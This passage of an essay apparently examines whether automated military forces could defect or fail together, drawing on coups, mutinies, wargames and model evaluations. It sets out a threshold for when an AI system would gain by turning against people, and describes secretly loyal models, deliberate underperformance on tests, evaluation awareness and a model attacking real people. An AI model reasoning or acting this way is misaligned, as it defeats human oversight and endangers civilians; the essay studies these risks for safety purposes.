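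Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that AI systems might gain influence faster or more surely through a catastrophe than by working within existing institutions. The systems might predict that people would otherwise unite to take their influence back. In a crisis, the systems could also seize people's resources, or people might willingly give them more power in the hope that they would deal with the crisis.

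Dai also doubted that such a failure needs strong commitments. During China's Warlord Era in the early twentieth century, many military commanders became warlords in the same period without especially strong coordination. Dai thought that today's leaders, particularly in rich democracies, don't all launch coups because they can't see anything to do afterwards that would be better than using the power they already have.

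Ngo's objection amounts to saying that L is large for powerful systems and G is small. Dai's reply changes the value of staying loyal. Suppose a system expects to lose an amount S if it does nothing, because people will replace it or take back its influence. It should then turn if pG − (1 − p)L is greater than −S, which gives

**p > (L − S) / (G + L)**

With G at 1, L at 9 and S at 4, the threshold is 0.5, the same as in the war. If S is as large as L, the threshold is zero, because the system has nothing to lose by trying. A plan to retire a model could make it more dangerous if the model learns of the plan while it still controls weapons. Ngo's argument works best for systems that are secure in their positions, and an army that replaces its models every few months may have few such systems.

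Ngo answered that the main question was whether a group of systems that would benefit from a catastrophe could coordinate to cause one while other systems opposed them. This seemed difficult if each system were about as powerful as a company today, but fairly easy if each were about as powerful as a country. Ngo thought AI systems would probably reach that point eventually if alignment remained unsolved, but was quite uncertain. It would depend on the balance between attack and defence, how many powerful systems were mostly aligned, and how willing the others were to gamble.

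Dai then pointed out that the systems might refrain from causing a catastrophe simply because they expect to gain control of nearly everything without one. Ngo mainly questioned whether things would go wrong in this particular way, so the two disagreed less than it first appears. A stable arrangement among powerful AI systems would prevent the collapse in Christiano's story, but it would not return control to people.

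### What punishing small failures teaches

Operators could try to deal with misbehaviour while it is still minor. Christiano's talk describes increasingly serious ways an AI system might earn a high reward dishonestly. The mildest is flattering the people who judge its work. It might also write code that breaks the tests used to check it, or create false logs to hide errors. More seriously, it might compromise a server so that investigators can't find out what happened. In the most extreme case, AI systems together take power from people, and nobody can go back and lower the reward.

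Christiano told an audience member that he didn't expect a system to keep doing more and more dangerous things. If people detect and penalise every step except the last, the earlier steps are mistakes that training should remove. As with the broken server, the system may learn to behave well or only to avoid a penalty, and either would produce a long period of good conduct.

A system trained with penalties learns that L, in the coordination condition, is large while people remain in control. It learns nothing directly about what happens after people have lost control, because no training example can come from that situation. A system that has learned only to avoid penalties might therefore reject every small opportunity and accept a large one.

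Another audience member asked whether AI systems might first take over a single country, such as North Korea. Christiano thought local failures would occur if some systems had aims as small as controlling one computer for thirty seconds. Those failures would be excellent evidence of a problem. The danger comes from then training systems not to repeat them, because the systems might learn that if they are going to do something bad, "it's got to be bigger".

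Developers have reason to be cautious about training against small failures. If an automated unit ignores an order in an exercise, its developers can penalise the behaviour and run the exercise again. If the unit then obeys, they have either fixed the fault or trained the unit to recognise exercises. They would learn more if they found out why it disobeyed before penalising it, and kept some exercises out of training to use as tests.

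In the talk, Christiano described these conclusions as fairly plausible, with probabilities in the tens of per cent. Christiano also thought that, if these problems are real, laboratory experiments would probably give clear evidence of them in advance.

### Buying from several suppliers

An obvious precaution is to buy automated forces from more than one company, which works well against common-cause failures. The faulty CrowdStrike file did not affect computers running Linux or macOS, so an organisation with a mixture of machines kept some of them running. In the example of the five forces, reducing the shared fraction of failures from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would cut the chance of losing all five from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. But the suppliers have to be really different, and two defence contractors that build on the same AI model count as one supplier for this purpose. Even separately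 trained models may make many of the same mistakes, and researchers can measure this overlap.

Diversity has costs too. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid it because more complicated equipment leads to more human errors in maintenance.

Using several companies helps less reliably against coordinated defection. Suppose each company's training method has a 50 per cent chance of producing systems that would turn if they expected others to. If one company supplies all five forces, the chance that all five would turn is 50 per cent. If five companies supply them and their chances are independent, that falls to about 3 per cent, which is a large improvement if a takeover needs all five. If a takeover needs only three, the chance is still 50 per cent. With five companies there is also a 97 per cent chance that at least one force would turn, so the government is more likely to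 have some disloyal systems than if it had bought them all from one company.

The systems' chances of failing may not be independent. Companies that use similar training methods may produce systems with similar motives, even if they share no code. Two very different systems can also coordinate if each can predict what the other will do. Different designs probably make that prediction harder, which lowers p, but the systems could compensate by communicating.

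Having varied forces protects a government from defection mainly if some of them would oppose the ones that defect. The government would need good reason to believe that those forces would stay loyal even when they expected to lose, and they would have to be strong enough to win. Human soldiers might be the best candidates, if the army still has enough of them.

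## What coups and mutinies show about who controls armed force

Human soldiers have often defected too. Whole garrisons have stopped obeying within a day, and small groups of officers have taken over countries while most of the army stood by. These episodes are the nearest thing to direct evidence about the ignored order in Christiano's story, because some of the rulers also learned how little authority they had left only when they tried to use it.

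### Soldiers who would not fire

In February 1917 strikes and bread riots brought much of Petrograd, then the Russian capital, to a halt. Tsar Nicholas II, away at army headquarters, telegraphed the local commander, General Sergei Khabalov, to end the disorder by the next day. At first the soldiers obeyed. On Sunday 26 February (11 March in the Western calendar), several units, including a training detachment of the Volynsky regiment, fired into the crowds and killed dozens of people.

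The men of the detachment talked about it in their barracks that night, and on Monday morning they refused to go out again. They killed their captain, a crime that carried the death penalty. Their best hope was for so many others to join them that nobody could punish them, so they brought out the soldiers from the neighbouring barracks. By evening tens of thousands had joined, and perhaps two thousand men still obeyed Khabalov. Tsar Nicholas sent a general with troops from the front, but they achieved nothing, and the tsar abdicated on Thursday.

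A company of the Pavlovsky regiment had already mutinied on the Sunday, and loyal troops disarmed it within hours. The Volynsky regiment belonged to the same garrison and had much the same grievances, but only its mutiny spread. Anyone who judged the garrison's loyalty that night by how easily it dealt with the Pavlovsky company would have been badly wrong.

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig against the East German government. The country's leader, Erich Honecker, had told regional party chiefs to prevent further protests, and several thousand police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting in the city. The militiamen were local factory workers, and some had not turned up. Three party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur and two other well-known residents in an appeal for calm, which loudspeakers broadcast through the streets.

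A month before the Berlin Wall opened, Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief in the district, saw the size of the crowd and telephoned Berlin for instructions. Egon Krenz, who oversaw security in the national leadership, promised to call back. Hackenberg waited, then told the forces to hold back and defend only themselves. By the time Krenz called to approve this, the marchers had gone most of the way round the city centre.

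Nobody in charge in Leipzig was willing to give the order to shoot, so the soldiers never had to decide whether to obey it. Something similar happened in Moscow in August 1991, when senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into the city. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, resisted from the parliament building. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, describes how Yeltsin's side, which had far less force, spread the story that the plotters were decrepit old men whose troops were deserting in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their soldiers would not obey and called off the attack on parliament at the last moment. The coup soon collapsed.

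Perhaps the soldiers would have attacked if someone had ordered them to. The plotters lost control of the army because of their own beliefs about it, and this protected many people. The AI stories don't include this way of losing control of an army.

### An army with no ties at home

Al-Salih Ayyub, sultan of Egypt in the 1240s, tried to get more reliable troops by buying them. These mamluks were mostly young Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea. He had them trained as cavalry and housed his best regiment, the Bahriyya, on an island in the Nile. The mamluks had no relatives in Egypt and owed their careers to him, and they served him well.

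Al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, died in November 1249, while a French crusading army was in the Nile delta. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, hid the death, and the Bahriyya, his regiment of mamluks (slave soldiers), did much to defeat the crusaders. His son Turanshah then arrived to take the throne, gave the best posts to his own men and reportedly threatened the Bahriyya's leaders. The Bahriyya killed him in May 1250. They made Shajar al-Durr sultan, and within months one of the mamluk commanders, Aybak, had married her and taken the throne. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

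A sultan had cut his soldiers' ties to the population, and they stayed loyal for as long as he lived. But they were loyal to him because he had bought and trained them, and his heir did not inherit that loyalty. The heir then gave them a strong reason to rebel by making it clear that he meant to replace them. In terms of the coordination condition from the theory of joint defection, the soldiers now stood to lose a lot by staying loyal.

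A government that buys an automated army faces a version of Turanshah's problem, even though there is no reason to expect software to feel gratitude to the company that trained it. The machines' dispositions come from whoever trained them, perhaps under an earlier government, and do not change when the government takes formal command.

### Coups as guesses about other people

Political scientists have compiled records of hundreds of coup attempts, which helps because a few vivid cases could support almost any theory. Singh's *Seizing Power* uses 300 hours of interviews with participants and a list of 471 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. About half, 238, succeeded.

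Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person "has an incentive to do what others are doing", as quoted in Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*. People often picture a coup instead as a battle, which the better-armed side wins, or as a kind of election among officers, which the more popular side wins. An officer who picks the losing side may face a firing squad, and an even split may start a civil war, so each officer tries to work out which side the rest will join. Orbach reports that most of the Ghanaian officers in the study said their own politics had little to do with their choice. They thought about their own interests and their responsibility for their soldiers.

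This explains why plotters have so often headed first for the radio station. On Singh's account, they should use the broadcast to announce that they have already won and that everybody important supports them, rather than to argue that their cause is just. The announcement may become true because officers believe it. Sutton (2016), in a review of *Seizing Power*, gives the book's phrase for this, "making a fact".

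The theory also correctly predicts that generals, who have the connections and standing to make victory look certain, succeed more often than captains. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, compiled their own list of 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. They separated officers who already belonged to the political elite, such as defence ministers and members of juntas, from those who did not. The elite officers succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts and the others in 29 per cent. That works out at about 146 successes in 191 attempts against 83 in 286.

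But these numbers fit the battle theory nearly as well. Sutton points out that a higher rank may simply give an officer more troops. The 1991 coup attempt in Moscow is better evidence for the coordination theory, because the side with more force lost.

Orbach's main complaint is that the theory leaves too little room for ideology, and his examples are good. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, both the plotters and their opponents assumed that soldiers would not follow the generals while Hitler lived. The plotters kept telling other officers that the whole army was with them, but nobody could believe this once they knew Hitler had survived the bomb. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers assassinated several leaders and occupied part of the capital. Some undecided officers seemed ready to join them. Then the emperor, whom the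 rebels themselves regarded as divine, ordered the army to put down the rising, and support for it vanished.

These cases show where officers' expectations of each other come from more than they refute the coordination theory. Officers in Berlin and Tokyo could guess what the others would do because they had all learned to treat one man's word as final. This training is very effective at stopping coups, but it also means that the army will do nearly anything that man wants.

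Civilians may also matter more than Singh allows. The Turkish plotters of 2016 seized a television station and announced their success, as Singh's theory implies plotters should. But they had failed to capture or kill President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who spoke to the country through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded their tanks. Orbach concludes that plotters in a modern country can no longer silence the other side and have to compete with it to be believed.

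### What defections do to a government

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) examined 323 popular campaigns, violent and nonviolent, from 1900 to 2006 that sought to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. It counted security forces as defecting only when they systematically stopped carrying out the government's orders on a large scale, which is close to Christiano's case of an order being ignored. Security forces defected in about 52 per cent of successful nonviolent campaigns and about 32 per cent of successful violent ones.

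Their most striking finding is that defections multiplied the ratio of full successes to failures in nonviolent campaigns by 46. This is easy to misread as making success 46 times as likely. If there were one full success for every ten failures without defections, there would be 46 for every ten with them. Leaving partial successes aside, the chance of success would rise from about 9 per cent to about 82 per cent, which is nine times as high. For violent campaigns, defections made no statistically significant difference.

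The causes are much less clear. Stephan and Chenoweth say their data cannot establish causality because they did not record the order of events within each campaign. Defections might bring a government down, or soldiers might leave a government that is already falling, as the coordination theory would predict. Stephan and Chenoweth also expected nonviolent methods to make defections more likely, but they found no significant effect. Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without a large defection, so a government can fall even if its army keeps obeying.

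The wider claim, that nonviolence works better than violence, is now in dispute. *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) re-examined *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011), the well-known book that followed the article. It found that some results were misreported in the book's favour and that others changed under reasonable alternative methods of analysis. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. In August they defended the evidence as "surprisingly strong" in the title of a working paper listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*. The dispute is mostly about which tactics work best for protesters. Soldiers' obedience matters whichever side is right, but the figure of forty-six comes from the same line of research and deserves some caution.

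Treating defection as a single thing may also have hidden differences between its forms. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, separate these forms and find that nonviolent campaigns make soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the government openly or withdraw their support. Soldiers are more likely to desert or switch sides in violent campaigns. A soldier facing an unarmed crowd can usually get away with aiming high or arriving late, and a government may not realise for some time how many of its soldiers are doing this.

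Rulers who fear their own armies often take precautions against a coup, such as splitting the forces into rival units or creating a special guard. *Military Defection* (Dahl 2016) finds that large defections during protests are more likely under rulers who have taken a broad set of these precautions. The precautions may not cause the defections, since rulers may take them because their armies are already disloyal. Either way, a government that looks stable can collapse quickly, and an outsider who counts its safeguards may wrongly conclude that it is secure.

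### What carries over to machines

The best-supported lesson is that control of an armed force depends partly on what its members and leaders expect from one another. This could also be true of AI systems. If so, a record of obedience would be weak evidence that the next order will be obeyed, as it was in Petrograd. The lessons of Moscow and Leipzig are harder to apply to AI, because the rulers' uncertainty protected people there, and automation may remove that uncertainty.

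Suppose a leader orders a force of 500 to arrest the legislature. If the force consists of human soldiers who each have an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, about 50 will refuse, and there is almost no chance that all will comply. If it consists of copies of one AI model that all receive the same order, there may be a 90 per cent chance that all comply and a 10 per cent chance that all refuse. The average number of refusals is 50 in both cases. But 50 soldiers who refuse can persuade others, warn the legislature or at least make the leader nervous, while the automated force will most likely have no refusers to do this.

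The leader might not have to guess whether the model would obey. With access to a private copy, he could give it the order in a simulation and see what it did. Plotters who depend on human officers can't do this. Sounding out a colonel is dangerous because he may report them, and what he says in private may differ from what he does when the tanks are in the street. The model could also behave differently if it recognised the simulation, but the leader would still know much more than the Moscow plotters did.

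Speed also matters. The mutiny in Petrograd spread from one barracks to the next at walking pace, whereas a defection in an automated force could spread before any human heard of it. In Leipzig, the evening stayed peaceful partly because Krenz was late in ringing Hackenberg back. An automated force with orders to prevent the march might have broken it up while Hackenberg waited.

Machines would also lack the ties that the Leipzig militiamen had to the crowd. Developers could try to train an automated army to care about the people in front of it, but they would have to decide which people it should care about, a choice no government has had to make for its conscripts.

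Singh's theory also assumes that both sides want to avoid a fight. Human officers in a coup usually don't want to kill one another, so a bluff can decide the outcome, but some AI systems might not care how many machines they lost. If both sides were willing to fight to the end, a coup would be much more like a battle, and the side with better weapons or better hackers would have the advantage.

One difference favours the government. As Shulman said in the interview with Patel, training rewards AI plotters for exposing their own conspiracy as long as people control the training. Al-Salih could not have asked his mamluks for an honest report on what they would do to his son, but a developer can at least try this with a model, in thousands of invented situations, and can also examine its internal workings. However, a model can also do badly in a test on purpose, as a soldier might deliberately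 aim high, and its developers might mistake this for a lack of skill.

### Armies that obey too few people

History gives at least as much reason to worry about obedient forces as about disobedient ones. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a scenario in which the machines work perfectly and a handful of people use them to take over the state. This could happen even in an established democracy. Coups are now rare in such countries because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, but a force without human soldiers could operate without that loyalty or expectation.

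A leader could get such a force openly, without anyone planning a coup when the army buys it. In a scenario from Forethought, tension with a rival country is rising and the military is hurrying to buy robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey presidential orders. The developers train them to follow both the president and the law, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. Years later the president gives an illegal order, and some of the robots carry it out.

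Loyalty could also be secret. The chief executive of an AI company might have replaced most of the staff with obedient AI systems. These systems could train the next generation to serve the chief executive while appearing to serve customers, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Eventually one of these successors designs or runs the army's weapons. Inspecting it at purchase may be far too late, because it inherited its hidden aim from systems the army never saw, and those systems may have worked hard to get it through the tests.

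By 2025 researchers could train models to hide an aim until a particular moment, though Forethought judged such deception basic and easy to discover. Detection may improve as fast as concealment. The greater danger is that the leading company is so far ahead of its inspectors that only its own systems, which may be compromised, can check its work.

Other routes need neither kind of loyalty. A few people might have exclusive access to AI systems that are far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. They could break into the army's machines, disable some and command the rest, or they could build their own force. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company with automated factories makes a swarm of tiny drones when the government tries to break it up. Building a private army has always required so many people that somebody would talk, but automated factories need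 very few.

Plotters would not need to control the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. AI could help with this too, even if all the soldiers are human. Suppose most officers rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters who hacked it could make it tell every officer at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This would be a modern version of seizing the radio station, but it would avoid the Turkish plotters' difficulty because each officer would hear the news from a source that had been reliable for years.

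Forethought's scenarios involve AI systems that surpass the best human experts in the relevant skills, and Forethought expects armies to be cautious about giving such systems weapons. The scenarios are much less likely if several companies have equally good systems and share them widely. Even so, they require fewer unusual assumptions than an AI revolt, because they need a person rather than an AI system to want power, and hundreds of people have wanted it enough to attempt a coup.

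A coup of this kind can also turn into a machine revolt. Forethought notes that if the plotters' systems only appear loyal, the coup may succeed for a while, until the systems take power from the plotters. The leader would then be in the position of the officials in Christiano's story, with no legislature, independent court or human army left to help.

### When a refusal is a good sign

The obvious protection is a robot force that refuses to take part in a coup, which would restore some of the check that human soldiers provide when they refuse orders. But to a president, robots that refuse to march on the legislature look the same as robots that have escaped human control, because in both cases the order has no effect. Making every refusal impossible would protect the president from a machine revolt but leave everyone else exposed to the president. Developers who allow refusals need a way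 to tell good ones from bad ones.

Errors make it difficult in practice to rely on machines to refuse coup orders. Suppose an automated force receives 10,000 orders in ten years, and one of them is part of a coup. If the machines refuse 99 per cent of coup orders and wrongly refuse 1 per cent of lawful ones, they will refuse about 100 lawful orders and, very probably, the coup order. Officers will have learned that a refusal is almost always a mistake, perhaps one that led to deaths. They will want a way to override refusals, which is what the leader of a coup would need.

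The developers would have to cut the rate of wrongful refusals to about 1 in 10,000 for even half of the refusals to be correct. That might be possible for flagrant cases, such as an order to arrest judges. But most plotters would justify the order by claiming that the judges were foreign agents or that a court had approved the arrest, and Forethought expects them to have AI help in writing the justification. If a model rejects 90 per cent of such stories, and its reactions are independent, someone who can try twenty stories on a private copy has about an 88 per cent chance of finding one it accepts.

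A machine's behaviour after refusing an order is more informative than the refusal. If it stops, explains itself to a court or legislature as well as to its commander, and lets people switch it off, it has given up the power that a rebel would want to keep. A system with aims of its own could imitate this if it expected people to switch it on again soon, but it would be taking a real risk that grows with each day it stays off. A force that refuses an order and then seizes the command centre to prevent worse orders has rebelled, even if it has good reasons, as the Bahriyya probably thought they had.

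### Who decides what a machine may refuse

Proposals for settling this differ mainly in whose judgement they trust. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would have government AI agents refuse illegal orders. An advantage of relying on law is that people outside the army write it, publish it and can argue about it in court. A force that obeyed the law could have seriously obstructed the plotters in Moscow in 1991, because they had no constitutional right to remove Gorbachev.

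It would have been much less help in Petrograd. The tsar had the authority to send troops to restore order, and the soldiers who refused were committing mutiny. The same is probably true of Leipzig, where state law gave the police wide powers against an unauthorised march. Many of the refusals that people now admire were illegal at the time. In a constitutional crisis, as Forethought points out, the authorities may disagree about what is legal.

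Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgement. It forbids Claude ever to help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme military, economic or societal control. Some of its tests of legitimacy are whether the person gained power by a fair process or by fraud and coercion, whether that power is still subject to courts, elections and a free press, and whether the person is acting openly. A model that applied these tests might have refused to fire in Leipzig, where a law-following one might have fired. But commanders would find its refusals harder to predict and would have to trust a private company's account of legitimacy.

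The constitution also limits how Claude may act on its objections. It can decline to take part, as a conscientious objector does, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape when the people responsible for it want to stop or retrain it. The intended refusal is therefore passive, which makes it easier to tell from a revolt. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, but the company says it also trains some specialised models that do not fully fit it, and a military customer might well want one of those.

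Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it in September 2026, but it plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

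This works well against the revolts in Christiano's and Shulman's stories, since a force that reliably accepted shutdown could not hold out against people. It works less well against a coup, where the problem is the human in control. Much would depend on the rules that the model must not work around. If they forbid attacking the legislature, a model ordered to attack it would fail at the task and so, in effect, refuse the order. If they say only that the model must do what authorised people want, a president's robots would comply.

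Anthropic's and Microsoft's documents agree that a machine should not fight the people who want to switch it off, which a plotter could exploit. A president whose machine army refuses to join a coup could shut it down, retrain it and try again. The refusal would delay him, and delay often matters a great deal, since the coup in Moscow fell apart within three days. But a plotter could move faster by switching off most of the army and taking the capital with a small force of his own. Similarly, the president in one of Forethought's scenarios disables some machines and uses the rest to impose martial law.

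Forethought therefore recommends spreading control of military AI. No single person should be able to command enough of it to stage a coup. Orders would have to pass through several officials or be approved by several, perhaps with judges able to veto them. Armies would buy systems developed with AI from more than one company, so that the whole force is less likely to share a secret loyalty. Independent auditors would have full access to the models and their training data to look for hidden aims.

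The same idea can apply to shutdown and retraining. A single officer could have the right to stop one unit immediately, but stopping a large part of the army, or retraining it to change which orders it refuses, would require the agreement of people who do not answer to the president. Several humans would then each be able to refuse, as the soldiers in Petrograd were. Getting their agreement would also be slow. If the army's machines turned on their operators, the officials would have to agree on a general shutdown within minutes, and some might reasonably suspect that the alarm was the beginning of a coup.

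## Whether armed systems could fail together today

Whether automated forces could fail together depends partly on how similar their AI models are, which researchers have begun to measure. If they did, whether people lost control would depend on how much of the fighting and policing the models were doing, which has to be judged from real police forces and armies.

### The same mistakes from different companies

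A government that buys AI from several companies hopes that when one company's model is wrong, another's will be right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers to multiple-choice exam questions from more than 350 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The answers came from two public leaderboards, one from the company Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions) and the other Stanford University's HELM (71 models, 14,042 questions). For every pair of models, they counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

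Each HELM question has three wrong answers, so two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed 60 per cent of the time on average. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong answers, models picking at random would agree about 13 per cent of the time, and the average pair agreed 42 per cent of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to nearly every question that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

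Agreeing more often than blind choice would predict is a low bar, because exam writers choose wrong answers that look right, so human students would clear it too. Models had more errors in common when they came from the same company, shared a basic design or, more worryingly, were both more accurate. On HELM, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13. Kim and colleagues note that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same tendency with a different measure. An army that buys the best model from each of several companies will get fewer mistakes, but the models will have a larger share of those mistakes in common.

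These numbers cannot go directly into the beta-factor model of common-cause failure. They measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but a commander needs to know how often both are wrong at once. Suppose two target-recognition models each misjudge 10 per cent of vehicles. If their errors are independent, both misjudge the same vehicle 1 per cent of the time. If they misjudge exactly the same vehicles, both are wrong 10 per cent of the time. The agreement rate that Kim and colleagues report could be identical in the two cases.

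Their simulation of a job market comes closer to what a commander needs. Each firm has a model rank the applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, and it is fine for the models to agree on that. But a good applicant whom every model underrates gets no interview at all. Similarly, if every model mistook a civilian lorry for a rocket launcher, using a different model would not correct the error.

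Shared mistakes also weaken supervision. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes having one advanced AI agent monitor another as typical. Kim and colleagues tested models as judges of other models' answers. A judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, so judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from their own company. Having one company's model check another's is therefore better than having a model check itself, but not nearly as good as getting two independent opinions.

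This evidence comes from exam questions and résumés. Neither study tested the software that steers drones, which is usually much smaller than a chatbot and learns from different data. Models that make the same mistakes also won't necessarily refuse orders together. Two models might mistake the same lorry for a launcher, yet both stop as soon as an officer tells them to.

### AI models in command of simulated wars

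Experiments that put language models in command go back at least to 2024, when Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and foreign policy decisions for imaginary countries. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary of the results, every model escalated to some degree early on, sometimes suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Peaceful actions were more common than hostile ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violence or a nuclear strike.

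Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to imitate accidents, and the opponent could not tell.

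| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model made 14 appearances, so a single game changes these percentages by about 7 points. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because the simulated accidents raised an already extreme choice to the maximum. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike.

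Payne found that the three models behaved quite differently. When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had signalled, but it went well beyond its signals once nuclear weapons were involved. Gemini was erratic throughout. GPT-5.2 was passive unless the scenario had a deadline. If a government had put one of each in charge of its forces, the three would not all have done the same thing at once, which is somewhat reassuring after the exam results.

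But no model conceded anything in any game, however badly it was losing. Eight of the possible actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal gesture to surrender, and none was ever chosen. A force that mixed these models would therefore have been no more likely to concede than one that used a single model. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than giving way, or that the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game may also have discouraged concessions, since every match ended with a winner.

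Deadlines matter even more for joint failure. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time in open-ended games and every time in games with a deadline. If it had been tested only without deadlines, it would have seemed the safest of the three. A war puts many units under time pressure on the same day, so if the tests left out deadlines, every copy of the model might change its behaviour at once.

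Payne's models disobeyed no one because they played national leaders with nobody above them, so the games are evidence about judgement, not obedience. The simulations by Xu and colleagues are more relevant because they did include disobedience, and Fujimoto and Benz report that better reasoning did not reduce the problem. But a model that launches a strike against orders does the reverse of what happens in Christiano's quiet ending. None of these experiments gave one order to many armed agents and counted how many carried it out.

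### When a model suspects a test

Recent models often suspect that somebody is testing them. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, reports AISI's finding that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs in a test before its release. A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic checked in its own audits whether models acted on it, using tools that read their internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these tools linked awareness of a test to a real choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5.

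cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. For simulated wars, the direction is hard to guess. A model that recognises a game may use nuclear weapons more freely because nobody will die. It may also hold back because it expects a safety researcher to read the transcript. The rates in Payne's games could therefore be too high or too low as forecasts of what the same models would do in a crisis.

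An incident in July 2026 is a good reason not to dismiss bad behaviour in tests on these grounds. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, the model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers count such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model appears to think that nothing is real.

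This habit would be very dangerous in an army, because a model that has been through thousands of exercises may mistake a real war for another exercise. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, so changing suppliers might not remove it. This is probably the best experimental evidence so far that models from different companies could do serious harm for the same reason. However, it concerns attacks on computers, and nobody has shown the same thing in an armed force.

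### What police and armies have automated

Militaries automated defence against fast weapons long before they had language models. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself, because a sailor would be too slow.

The main US policy on such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban these weapons, but it requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review most new ones before development and again before use. Some operator-supervised defences that target only objects such as missiles are exempt from this review.

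Language models have mostly entered the US military as advisers. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of Claude (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). During the conflict with Iran that year, the US military confirmed that it was using advanced AI tools and said that humans made the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). That assurance does not cover how much time the humans had or what other information they could check. An officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds, with no other source of information, is a weak check on the model that produced it.

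Ukrainian pilots usually fly attack drones by watching a video feed. Russian jamming often cuts the link as a drone approaches its target, so some drones carry software that locks on to whatever the pilot has chosen and steers the last few hundred metres. Amodei calls the weapons used in Ukraine partially autonomous. People still choose most targets and have to carry the drones to the front, arm them and repair them.

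Much less is public about the Chinese armed forces. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco presented a vehicle that drives itself on combat-support missions and runs on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Such displays show what an army could buy, but they are poor evidence of what its units rely on. China has at least made a public commitment on nuclear weapons, in November 2024, when Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them.

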